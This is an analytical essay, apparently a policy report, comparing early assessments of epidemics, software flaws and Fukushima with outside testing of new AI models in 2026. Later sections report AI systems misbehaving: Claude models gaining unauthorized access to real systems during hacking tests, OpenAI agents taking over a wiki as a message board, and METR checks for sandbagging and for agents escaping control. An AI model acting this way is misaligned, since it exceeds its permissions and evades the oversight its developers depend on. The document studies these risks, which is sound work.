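The table lists early judgments from several fields. "Too high" means the threat looked bigger, faster or more harmful than it proved to be.

| Early judgment | Later evidence | Error | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 flu kills 7% of confirmed Mexican patients | About 0.02% of infected people died worldwide | Too high | Missed mild infections |
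| SARS: first fatality ratios | Rose as more outcomes became known | Too low | Deaths lag behind cases |
| Omicron infections double every 3 days | Every 1.56 days | Too low | Unclear |
| Omicron cuts the risk of attending hospital by 20–25% compared with Delta | By 44% | Too high | Few older patients; unrelated hospital visits |
| Omicron kills at least 600 people a day in England at its peak | About 250 or fewer | Too high | Pessimistic assumptions |
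| Heartbleed probably can't expose a server's private key | Outsiders stole one in nine hours | Too low | Tests on a quiet server |
| Second Log4j flaw scores 3.7 out of 10 | 9.0 | Too low | Testers had not found the worst attack |
| Log4Shell affects 35,863 packages | Just over 17,000 | Too high | Unclear description of the flaw |
| Log4Shell will do enormous damage | Little documented | Probably too high | Repairs; attackers' choices |
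| Fukushima Unit 1 has slight fuel damage | Most of the fuel had melted | Too low | Faulty gauge; reluctance to alarm |
| Unit 4's fuel pool is dry | It held water | Too high | Wrong source for the hydrogen |

Six of the eleven estimates were too high and five too low. The exact count means little, because these are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and someone else could split them differently. But a rule that fails this often is no use to an official who has to decide on the third day.

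Early estimates of the same event can even err in opposite directions. In the 2009 flu pandemic, the early fatality ratio was far too high, while the number of deaths was far too low. Countries reported about 18,400 deaths to WHO during the pandemic, but CDC (2012) estimated that between 151,700 and 575,400 people died in the first year. The ratio was too high because infections were undercounted by a much larger factor than deaths.

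A narrower pattern does seem to hold for software. Early judgments of what an attacker could do were often too low, because testers can only report the best attack they have found so far. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it read too much into Mythos Preview's failure in one simulated attack. Exceptions include the third Log4j flaw, whose severity score later fell. Forecasts of total harm were more often too high, partly because people responded to the danger. But the pattern rests on only a few cases and doesn't hold for Fukushima, where the regulator more than doubled its estimate of the radioactive release.

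The likely direction of the error depends on how someone produced the estimate. A fatality ratio based on hospital patients is probably too high, and one based on people who tested positive last week is probably too low. If a ratio has both errors, somebody has to estimate the size of each.

### What can be fixed in the first week

The error caused by the delay between infection and death is the easiest to correct, because the correction needs only the growth rate and a reasonable estimate of that delay. Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, developed a version for outbreaks with only a few deaths so far. They tested it on Hong Kong's SARS outbreak, where the fatality rate was already known, before applying it to the 2009 flu. For a new disease, though, the delay is uncertain. The first deaths seen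 are the quick ones, so the delay looks shorter than it is and the correction is too small.

A popular shortcut for estimating the fatality ratio is to count only patients who have already died or recovered. Its accuracy depends on the disease. Ebola patients who die do so after about 9 days on average, while survivors take about 17 to recover. Deaths are therefore counted sooner, which makes the estimate too high, by about 5% in Britton and Scalia Tomba's example. With flu, mild cases recover before severe ones die, so the estimate is too low.

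Analysts can also correct for late reports if they know how long reports usually take. They can compare patients of the same age, as the Imperial team did with Omicron. Planners can avoid combining too many worst-case assumptions by working out how likely they are to occur together, which needs no new data.

Missing infections are harder to correct for, because no calculation can recover them from a list of hospital patients. Someone has to collect different data, which can take days or weeks. Imperial's use of travelers was among the quickest methods. *Case Fatality Rates Based on Population Estimates of Influenza-Like Illness* (Hadler, Konty and colleagues, 2010) describes how New York City health officials telephoned about 1,000 households in late May 2009 and about 1,000 more in June to ask who had been ill. The answers gave an estimate of how many people had flu-like symptoms, including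 those who never saw a doctor. Lipsitch and colleagues also suggest following healthy people who have been in contact with a patient. Those who later test positive are a fairer sample because they weren't chosen for being ill.

Garske and colleagues proposed estimating the fatality ratio in two steps. At the start of the outbreak, doctors would follow every known case to see what share needed hospital treatment. Later, when there were too many cases to follow, they would look only at hospital patients to see what share died. Multiplying the two shares gives the fatality ratio. If 5% of cases go to hospital and 10% of those patients die, the ratio is 0.5%.

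To estimate the ratio with a margin of error of about half the true value either way, doctors using the two-step method would need about 1,100 early cases and 200 hospital patients. Dividing deaths by cases directly would take 3,200 cases, all followed in detail. Both methods need more patients when the disease is milder. If the true ratio were 0.2%, the direct method would need 8,000 cases, and the two-step method would need 1,300 early cases and 500 hospital patients.

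Statistical margins of error don't reflect most of these problems. Garske and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which the simplest fatality ratio was badly wrong for weeks, yet had a narrow confidence interval. *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues, 2015) found that some common ways of fitting models to early data also produce large errors and greatly understate the uncertainty.

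For some questions, there is little to do but wait. An antibody survey can count infections that caused no symptoms, but it can't measure a virus's full reach until the virus has spread widely. Hine recommended exploring whether such surveys could run earlier in a pandemic. Counting the dead took longest. CDC announced the first global estimate in June 2012, more than three years after the first reports from Mexico, and the top of its range was still nearly four times the bottom.

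## The networks and preparation behind the fast cases

Most corrections analysts can make in the first week of an emergency need data that somebody was already collecting. The quickest assessments also relied on earlier work. South African scientists could recognize Omicron because they knew which variants were already circulating, and CAISI could rank DeepSeek's V4 Pro within a week because it had results for dozens of other models.

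Preparation doesn't always produce speed, though. Japan and the United States both had permanent nuclear emergency centers in 2011, and both misjudged Fukushima. Comparing the fast cases with the slow ones gives some idea of which preparations helped.

### SARS: a cause in 30 days, after four months of spread

The World Health Organization (WHO) used its response to SARS, a new and severe form of pneumonia, as a model for later outbreaks. SARS infected more than 8,000 people and killed about a tenth of them (LeDuc and Barry, *SARS, the First Pandemic of the 21st Century*, 2004). WHO issued a global alert on 12 March 2003, and five days later it brought together leading laboratories in ten countries to find the cause. The laboratories held daily teleconferences and exchanged samples and test materials, according to *A multicentre collaboration to investigate the cause of severe acute respiratory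 syndrome* (2003).

The laboratories first suspected the wrong family of viruses. On the third day, WHO's *Investigation of causative agent gains momentum* (2003) reported that research was focusing on the paramyxoviruses, which include the measles and mumps viruses. Laboratories in Hong Kong, Germany and Atlanta then isolated the same unknown coronavirus at almost the same time. By about 26 March, the network was working on the assumption that this virus caused SARS.

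Proving that the new coronavirus caused SARS took another three weeks. Under a traditional standard called Koch's postulates, researchers had to find the virus in all cases, grow it in pure culture, produce the disease with it in a new host, and find it again in that host. Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam completed the proof, and WHO announced the result on 16 April, 30 days after the network began. WHO's *Coronavirus never before seen in humans is the cause of SARS* (2003) credited all 13 laboratories that had joined the network by then.

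WHO attributed the speed to this collaboration, but it had organized the network and so was not a neutral judge. Three laboratories isolated the virus at nearly the same time, so one of them would probably have found it without the network. The collaboration may have helped more with the proof, because laboratories that had agreed to share the credit had less reason to hold back results or defend a rival theory.

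WHO also had existing networks to build on. Heymann and Rodier (2004), in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS*, describe an influenza network dating from 1947 and a wider outbreak network that WHO set up in 1997. In late February 2003, influenza laboratories began testing samples from a patient in Hanoi. They ruled out influenza, the cause WHO feared most.

Yet the same networks had missed the start of the epidemic. In late November 2002, a Canadian system that scans news reports picked up an influenza outbreak in China. WHO asked the Chinese authorities about it twice. They replied on 12 December that 22 of 23 influenza viruses were the ordinary type B and that the number of cases was normal for the season. The reply was reassuring and, as far as anyone knows, true. But SARS was probably spreading in Guangdong Province alongside influenza, and a system for monitoring influenza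 viruses could not detect it.

WHO first heard of the new disease on 10 February, almost three months after the outbreak began. *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity* attributes the delay to a lack of field investigators, laboratory testing and open reporting in southern China. The 30-day search for the cause therefore started about four months after the first known cases.

### South Africa's sequencing network

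South Africa was much better prepared in 2021. Its Network for Genomic Surveillance (NGS-SA) had been sequencing coronavirus genomes since 2020 and had already discovered the Beta variant. Five of the country's largest public laboratories and their partner universities launched the network in June 2020 with a government-backed grant (Giandhari, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2020).

Seven of the network's eight leaders had previously worked on HIV, according to *Leveraging South African HIV research to define SARS‐CoV‐2 immunity*. More than 4.8 million South Africans were receiving HIV drugs, and laboratories regularly sequenced HIV to check for drug resistance. The country therefore had sequencing machines, trained staff and researchers experienced in this kind of surveillance before the pandemic began.

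The founders also wanted to bring in private laboratories. This proved important because the private company Lancet noticed the missing S gene and produced the first South African genomes of Omicron. *Technological Barriers to Routine Genomic Surveillance for Vaccine Development Against SARS‐CoV‐2*, a review of sequencing in Africa, describes seven hubs that receive random positive samples from both private and government laboratories. Random samples show which variants are common, which helps laboratories recognize unusual ones.

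Preiser, Scheepers and colleagues (2021), in *The hunt for coronavirus variants*, also credited a central record of public laboratory results. They belong to the network, so they had some reason to praise it, but what happened in November 2021 largely supports them.

Timing helped too. Viana and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of South African coronavirus tests were positive between 10 October and 15 November, so a few odd results stood out. At the height of the Delta wave, Lancet would have had far more positive tests to look through, and a new variant would have taken longer to make up a noticeable share of them.

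Two international arrangements sped up the next steps. GISAID, the database to which Botswana and South Africa uploaded their genomes, started in 2008 for sharing influenza data. Its users agree to credit the laboratories that supply the sequences, which makes it less risky for scientists to share data before publishing a paper. On 23 November, South African scientists saw in the database that Botswana and Hong Kong had found the same virus.

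WHO also had a standing advisory group on virus evolution and published definitions for each category of variant. Because nobody had to choose members or define "variant of concern" first, the group could meet two days after South Africa notified WHO. It was doubtful whether Omicron met the definition, but WHO clearly had the authority to decide.

Botswana's laboratories found Omicron at almost the same time as South Africa's through ordinary weekly sequencing, without an odd PCR result to guide them, so routine sampling was enough to find the virus. The South African network's main advantage was that it could quickly work out how common the variant was by combining genomes with PCR results from across Gauteng.

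Many countries could have done neither. The review of African sequencing found that 24 countries could sequence the coronavirus, though some had stronger systems than others. *The Case for Genomic Surveillance in Africa* reports that a program led by Africa CDC, the continent's public health agency, and the sequencing company Illumina aimed to give all 55 of Africa's national public health institutes this ability by 2025.

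### Software teams and nuclear emergency centers

The response to Log4Shell also relied on existing arrangements, but they were looser. The Alibaba engineer who found the flaw could report it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which had a procedure for such reports. A shared numbering system gave each of the four Log4j flaws its own identifier, so companies and response teams in different countries could be sure they were discussing the same one. CERT-EU and similar teams already had lists of organizations to warn.

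In the US, CISA had launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative four months earlier as a standing group of government agencies and large technology companies. CISA could also legally order civilian federal agencies to act, and did so a week after the fix came out. The volunteers who maintained Log4j had no such backing. They worked through the weekend by choice, and the response would have been much slower if they hadn't.

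These arrangements spread information about the flaw well but were little help in finding copies of the flawed software. The few organizations that had kept a good inventory of their software did best, which is some of the clearest evidence from these cases that preparation helped.

Nuclear power had the most elaborate preparations. Japan had emergency centers, trained staff and the SPEEDI prediction system. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, had an operations center and its own prediction program. But without data from the Fukushima plant, the users of both programs had to guess how much radioactive material was escaping.

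### Five ingredients

Five things seem to have helped experts assess a threat quickly. For each, the table gives one case where it was present and one where it was largely missing.

| Ingredient | Where it helped | Where it was missing | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine measurement that gives a baseline | Omicron in South Africa | SARS in Guangdong | An influenza survey gave false reassurance |
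| Access to samples | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Fukushima | Foreign experts guessed at the state of the plant |
| Tests built beforehand | DeepSeek V4 Pro | SARS | Laboratories had to search for an unknown virus |
| People who already trust each other | Omicron in South Africa | The NRC and TEPCO | The NRC disbelieved a correct report about a fuel pool |
| A body entitled to declare a result | WHO on SARS and Omicron | Attacks using Log4Shell | Nobody could settle how much damage there had been |

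Access seems to be the hardest to replace. TEPCO's engineers knew their reactors thoroughly, but their knowledge did not make up for being unable to see whether Unit 1's cooling was working. Access can be indirect, though, as with the radiation readings outside the reactor.

Not having a test ready matters less when there is time to develop one. The SARS laboratories had no test for the new virus, but they had samples and general methods for growing viruses, and they identified it in 30 days. For an AI model, a month could be most of the time before a competitor releases something similar.

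Assessors need less trust when they can examine the threat themselves. CAISI could test V4 Pro without trusting DeepSeek, whereas the NRC could not inspect the Unit 4 pool and had to decide whether to believe TEPCO. Trusting TEPCO would not have helped much with Unit 1, because TEPCO was mistaken about it.

A body with the authority to announce a result can still be wrong, as the NRC was about the pool. Authority helps mainly by making clear whom to believe. Nobody made that clear at Fukushima, where the regulator, the prime minister's office and TEPCO gave differing accounts.

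These conclusions come from a handful of famous cases in which several factors were usually present together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. When DeepSeek released R1, for example, CAISI lacked both a mandate to examine foreign models and many of the tests it had later.

### What the AI institutes had ready

When Claude Mythos Preview arrived, AISI already had tests and baseline scores for earlier models from more than two years of work. AISI got access to the new model because Anthropic agreed to provide it. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's guide (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), calls the British government's role in testing "more institutionalized" than the American one, though companies take part voluntarily in both countries.

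CAISI has far less money. According to IFP, it has roughly $15 million for the 2026 financial year, made up of $10 million from Congress and part of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The administration asked for $27 million for 2027, close to the $26 million a year that IFP estimates a minimal center would need. Such a center could run basic evaluations but would have to drop many of CAISI's other tasks. The administration prepared the request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

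The largest technical item in IFP's $84 million estimate for a fully equipped center is $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, followed by $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. To support the estimate, IFP consulted people at leading testing organizations and compared the proposed staffing with AISI's.

IFP's assumption that most tests will last many years before they need major updates looks too optimistic. It would let CAISI hire test builders at the start and later move them to other work. But AISI's hacking puzzles became too easy for the best models about a year after a model first solved an expert-level one. If other tests become too easy as quickly, CAISI will have to keep paying people to build new ones, and the cost could exceed IFP's estimate.

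A larger budget for CAISI could not by itself have given CISA access to Mythos Preview in spring 2026.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump tried to address the government's access to new models in an executive order signed on 2 June 2026. He had dropped an earlier draft on 21 May after the industry objected. According to CIO Dive, the main change was to cut the time the government could examine new models before release from a maximum of 90 days to 30.

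*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create classified benchmarks for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the benchmarks to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Within the same 60 days, agencies also had to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to those models.

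The 30 days would end when the developer released the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, possibly well before any public release. If the order had been in force that spring and Anthropic had agreed, the government could have received Mythos Preview on 8 March, 30 days before the companies in Project Glasswing did.

Thirty days should be enough to run existing tests, since CAISI needed only seven for V4 Pro, but probably not to design new ones if a model turns out to be too good for the old tests. The order also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that was dangerous for another reason, such as its knowledge of biology.

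The order rules out compulsory licensing, and a developer can decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model or provide new money, and that a review might be too short to find the risks. Of the five ingredients, the order would improve access and address tests to some extent, but both would still depend on existing budgets and companies' goodwill.

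Outsiders cannot easily judge how the framework works because the White House has kept it secret. On 3 August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

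Hiding the test questions makes sense, but the reason for hiding the procedure is less clear. When nothing is said about a new model, a hospital or a foreign government can't tell whether the NSA has tested it and found nothing alarming or whether nobody has tested it.

### A testing center that stopped publishing

The American arrangements were also weakening even as the administration added to them. CIO Dive reported that NIST had removed its May announcement of CAISI's new testing agreements without explanation. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on the abilities of leading models. CAISI's assessments of two Chinese models still appeared in July, so the instruction may have applied only to American models or taken effect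 later.

By November the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The article gives the center's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, apparently leaving out the loan. The administration had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

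Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or suppress findings the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both outcomes are possible. Japan's nuclear regulator became vaguer about the melting at Fukushima around the time the prime minister's office asked to see its announcements in advance.

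A center that tests models without publishing its results can still inform the president, but it no longer gives everyone the same answer on the same day, as WHO did for Omicron. In April 2026, British ministers could write to businesses about Mythos Preview because AISI had published its results. American companies would now have to rely on AISI, the developers or private testers.

In June, the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CISA has also had cuts. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told CIO Dive that the effects of those cuts showed when the June order put the Treasury, which has no particular expertise in AI or cybersecurity, in charge of a new clearinghouse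 for software flaws.

### The price of reporting first

Even a well-funded network depends on people being willing to report what they find, and South Africa faced travel restrictions within days of reporting Omicron. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries on 25 November 2021, the day South African officials made the discovery public. American restrictions on travelers from eight countries took effect four days later. South Africa's government complained that it was being punished for its skill at sequencing.

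The bans had little chance of keeping the variant out, because it was already in the Netherlands by 19 November. They may have delayed some infections, but they also gave every other government a reason to sequence less or wait a week before announcing a new variant. The first country to announce one could lose tourists and trade, and a country that held back might avoid those losses.

Nobody has shown that governments have become slower to report since then. South African scientists announced two more Omicron lineages, BA.4 and BA.5, in spring 2022, so the bans did not silence them. The bans may discourage reporting more in countries where scientists need a minister's permission to publish, but withheld reports would leave little trace.

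WHO's travel advice during SARS gave countries a better incentive to report cases promptly. Heymann and Rodier explain that WHO asked people to avoid places where health workers could no longer link every case to a known chain of infection. A country could report its first cases without becoming subject to this advice if it kept track of how they were linked.

AI developers face a similar problem. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 soon after their launch. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine how requiring the company to suspend a model with advanced hacking abilities might affect the industry's willingness to comply. If a company can lose its product by telling the government about a dangerous ability, while a competitor can decline to take part in the framework, the company has a reason to search less thoroughly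 for such abilities or to report less about them.

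## Where the precedents fail for a jump in AI capability

An AI developer can keep a dangerous ability secret because it may have the only copy of the model. South Africa could not have hidden Omicron for long, since Botswana found the variant independently within days. Other differences also make an AI model harder to assess than a virus or a software flaw, though a few make it easier.

### The developer decides who gets to look

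Outsiders learned of a jump in the capability of OpenAI's Astra model because the company chose to tell them. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of the model's development. Its internal evaluations had found significant progress in coding and hacking, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

Even experts a developer invites in may be unable to publish what they find. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent the late summer and autumn of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports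 that midway through the study, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticized redactions.

TEPCO also held nearly all the information about Fukushima. The problem should be easier to solve for AI, because a developer can give testers access to a model almost at once. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR had also secured the right to say whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had redacted. Releasing a model's weights removes the problem entirely, but until then the developer decides whether to give anyone access.

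### One version, one set of tools, one budget

Viruses change too, but by chance and usually over weeks or months. A developer can improve a model deliberately and replace it before testers have published anything, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Users can also make an unchanged model more capable by giving it better tools or more computation.

AISI's experiments with larger token budgets show how large this effect can be. The larger budget led to a sevenfold increase, or about 2.8 doublings, in the length of hacking task that leading models could reliably complete. At AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, that equals about 13 months of progress. The comparison is rough, but it means that two competent teams using different token budgets could test the same model in the same week and reach estimates of its capability that differ by about a year of progress.

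Testers can deal with part of this by naming the exact version and reporting results at several budgets. Their findings then remain true of that version, but officials still have to check whether it is the one people are using.

In a progress report, METR (2026) suggests another way to assess the risk that models act against their developers' intentions (misalignment). It thinks reviewing a whole company periodically is much more promising than reviewing each model when it goes public. A periodic review would cover models that a company uses only internally. But it could miss a jump that happened just after the review, so governments would still need a way to test a single model quickly.

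### What a failed test can show

Failures are weaker evidence than successes partly for a simple statistical reason. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is

(1 − p)^n.

If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, ten attempts would all fail about 60% of the time. Yet a criminal who could run the same attack 100 times would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below p, testers need roughly 3/p failures in a row, or about 300 for a rate of 1%.

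This calculation covers only the setup that the testers used. Three hundred failures with poor tools are weak evidence of what the model would do with good ones, because better elicitation raises p itself. Virologists have a similar problem when they test for immune escape in a laboratory, but a model's performance also depends on how well its instructions are written, and people's infectiousness does not.

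The best reply is that testers can look for reasons to distrust a model's failure on a test. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to read through the model's reasoning and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) also describes an "assurance checklist" of questions for OpenAI, whose answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. This evidence is useful, though some of it depends on what OpenAI told METR. METR expected the approach to need considerable work as models improved.

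### Abilities without a natural unit

Epidemiologists agree on what counts as an infection, even though they may disagree about how many they have missed. Skill at hacking or AI research has no such agreed unit. One substitute is what METR calls a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can reliably complete.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data on software tasks because METR had treated the average time of successful human attempts as exact. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

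The trend holds up better than the individual values for the same reason that analysts could measure Omicron's growth while testing missed most infections. If every measured horizon is wrong by the same factor k, then

log(kh) = log k + log h,

so the whole line moves up or down without changing its slope. Testers can therefore say that a new model is well above the trend with more confidence than they can say it does a full day's work. This fails if k changes along the way. Perhaps stronger experts timed the harder tasks, for example, which would make those tasks look too short and progress too slow. ErnestScribbler could not check this and asked METR for the data.

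Models may also pass some tasks by remembering the solutions. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, 64 of the tasks in HCAST (about 34%), a collection that METR draws on, have public solutions that are almost certainly in leading models' training data. It is unclear how many of those 64 are among the 97 tasks that METR used for its trend. Private tasks would help if outsiders are willing to trust the people who keep them.

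Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) concluded in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research "are getting harder to measure". Mathematics is a partial exception because a computer can check a formal proof, but no program can check whether a model would be good at planning a fraud or running a laboratory.

### No cases to count before release

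By the time South African scientists recognized Omicron, it had infected thousands of people, and those infections provided data for assessing the threat. An unreleased AI model has no users outside the company, so nobody can measure its effects on the world.

METR (2026) encountered this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

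METR agreed in May because it had run more tests of its own since the model's release, and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. The lack of such reports is a kind of case count, but a weak one, since a company that had automated its research might not announce it. This evidence was also unavailable when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model.

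Developers can get some data earlier. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement, and records of how employees use a model could be studied like a small early outbreak. A limited release to trusted companies would provide more data. But neither group resembles the criminals officials worry about, so both may be poor guides to misuse, just as South Africa's students were a poor guide to how Omicron would affect old people. Differences in effort can also distort the data. Companies with Mythos Preview found more flaws partly because they were searching harder.

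### What METR could conclude with more than a few days

Outside testers have had anywhere from no time to several months. Two METR projects from early 2026 were among the longer ones. On 12 March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's 11 February report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally over one month, and published the results two months later.

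| Outside assessment | Time | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5.1 | None before release, reportedly | Not applicable |
| CAISI and AISI, Kimi K3 | 7 days from release to publication | Hacking ability |
| AISI, Mythos Preview | At most 7 weeks from first access to publication | Hacking ability |
| METR, sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 29 days from the report's date to publication | Would the model cause harm by sabotage? |
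| METR, four companies | 1 month of study, about 2 more to publication | Could internal agents escape control? |
| METR, acceleration at Anthropic | 11 weeks of study, 1 more to publication | How much is AI speeding up AI research? |

The quick assessments covered what a model could do, while the slower ones covered how models would behave or how they were affecting a whole company, and the extra time did not always produce a firm answer.

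In the October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its attempts to train good behavior.

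Three months after the date the report covered, outside experts accepted its conclusion. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Reading the internal version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Outsiders might be able to learn more in three months than this review did. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the broader access that METR's other team had. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

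The acceleration study is a better test of how much time and access help. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working on it full-time for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny reports that METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark index gave 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses of it gave 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. That could mean Anthropic's older scores were too low, or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

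METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It also found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

More time might not have narrowed these ranges much. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Fukushima's engineers lacked data that would have settled the question of the melted fuel, whereas here people had the data but could not agree on what it meant.

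This uncertainty made it hard to tell whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in its private report, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A rule that triggers at a precise value is hard to apply when the best available measurement could be well above or below that value.

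The study suggests that some questions would remain open even if a government had excellent access and far more time than it expected. It doesn't show that every assessment needs eleven weeks, because its questions were broader than those a government would usually ask in the first week after a jump.

### Where AI is easier to study

Testers can run many copies of a model at once, which makes up for a shortage of time better than anything available to an epidemiologist. For a decent estimate of the fatality ratio in the 2009 flu pandemic, doctors would have had to follow more than 1,000 patients as they fell ill. The 300 attempts needed to put a model's success rate below 1% could all start on the same afternoon, if somebody paid for the computation.

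Testers can also freeze a version of a model and return to it later with a better test. They can change one thing, such as the tools or the wording of a task, and keep the rest the same. A model's output is partly random, so two runs may differ, but testers can measure that variation by repeating the test. Researchers can't rerun an outbreak under different conditions, such as England's Omicron wave without the precautions that people took in December.

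Records of AI activity are also better. Researchers looking for early Heartbleed attacks had recordings from only a few networks, with gaps of many months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much more thorough search, in which the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in July and found three incidents where Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The testing environment was supposed to have no internet connection but had one by mistake.

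That search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

A search on that scale would be impossible in most fields, but nobody did it until about seven months after the first break-in, even though the records already existed. Anthropic used Claude to check Claude's own transcripts, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the search, and the records make that possible.

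### A sample of famous cases

A more basic objection is that these are the wrong precedents to learn from. People remember Omicron's first week because it went well, and few would write about a variant that took four months to characterize and then disappeared.

Selection of this kind can distort the picture badly. Suppose experts correctly assess a share s of new threats within days, and that people are k times as likely to remember those cases as the others. The share of fast successes among remembered cases is then

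ks / (ks + 1 − s).

If experts succeed 20% of the time and people are four times as likely to remember a success as a failure, half of the remembered cases will be successes. Nobody knows the real success rate or how much more likely people are to remember a success. In some fields they may even be more likely to remember a failure, because disasters are memorable too. Fukushima, for example, is famous partly because the experts got so much wrong.

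Omicron was also unusually easy to assess because it was the fifth variant of concern, after Alpha, Beta, Gamma and Delta, and scientists had been studying the virus intensively for almost two years.

The same virus was much harder to assess when it was new. WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Chinese scientists published the genome around 11 January, but on 14 January WHO was still relaying a preliminary finding that there was no clear evidence of spread between people. China confirmed on 20 January that the virus did spread this way. Officials' reluctance to publish bad news probably explains some of the delay, as it did at Fukushima. But the public waited almost three weeks for an answer to the most important question about the outbreak, even though the genome was available for more than a week of that time.

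AI has also had slow cases, including Anthropic's January incident. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes another, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. OpenAI apparently knew about this many months before the public did. A collection of first-week assessments will always include few threats that nobody notices for months.

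The objection rules out using these cases to calculate how often early assessments succeed. It is a weaker objection to using them to learn what delayed the experts. One badly designed water gauge shows that two instruments can be wrong together, however many reactors have good gauges. The sample also includes slow cases, such as SARS, where four months passed before anyone began looking for the cause. But a planner who remembers only Omicron will be too optimistic, even more so if the AI model can do something new.

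### Which precedent fits which question

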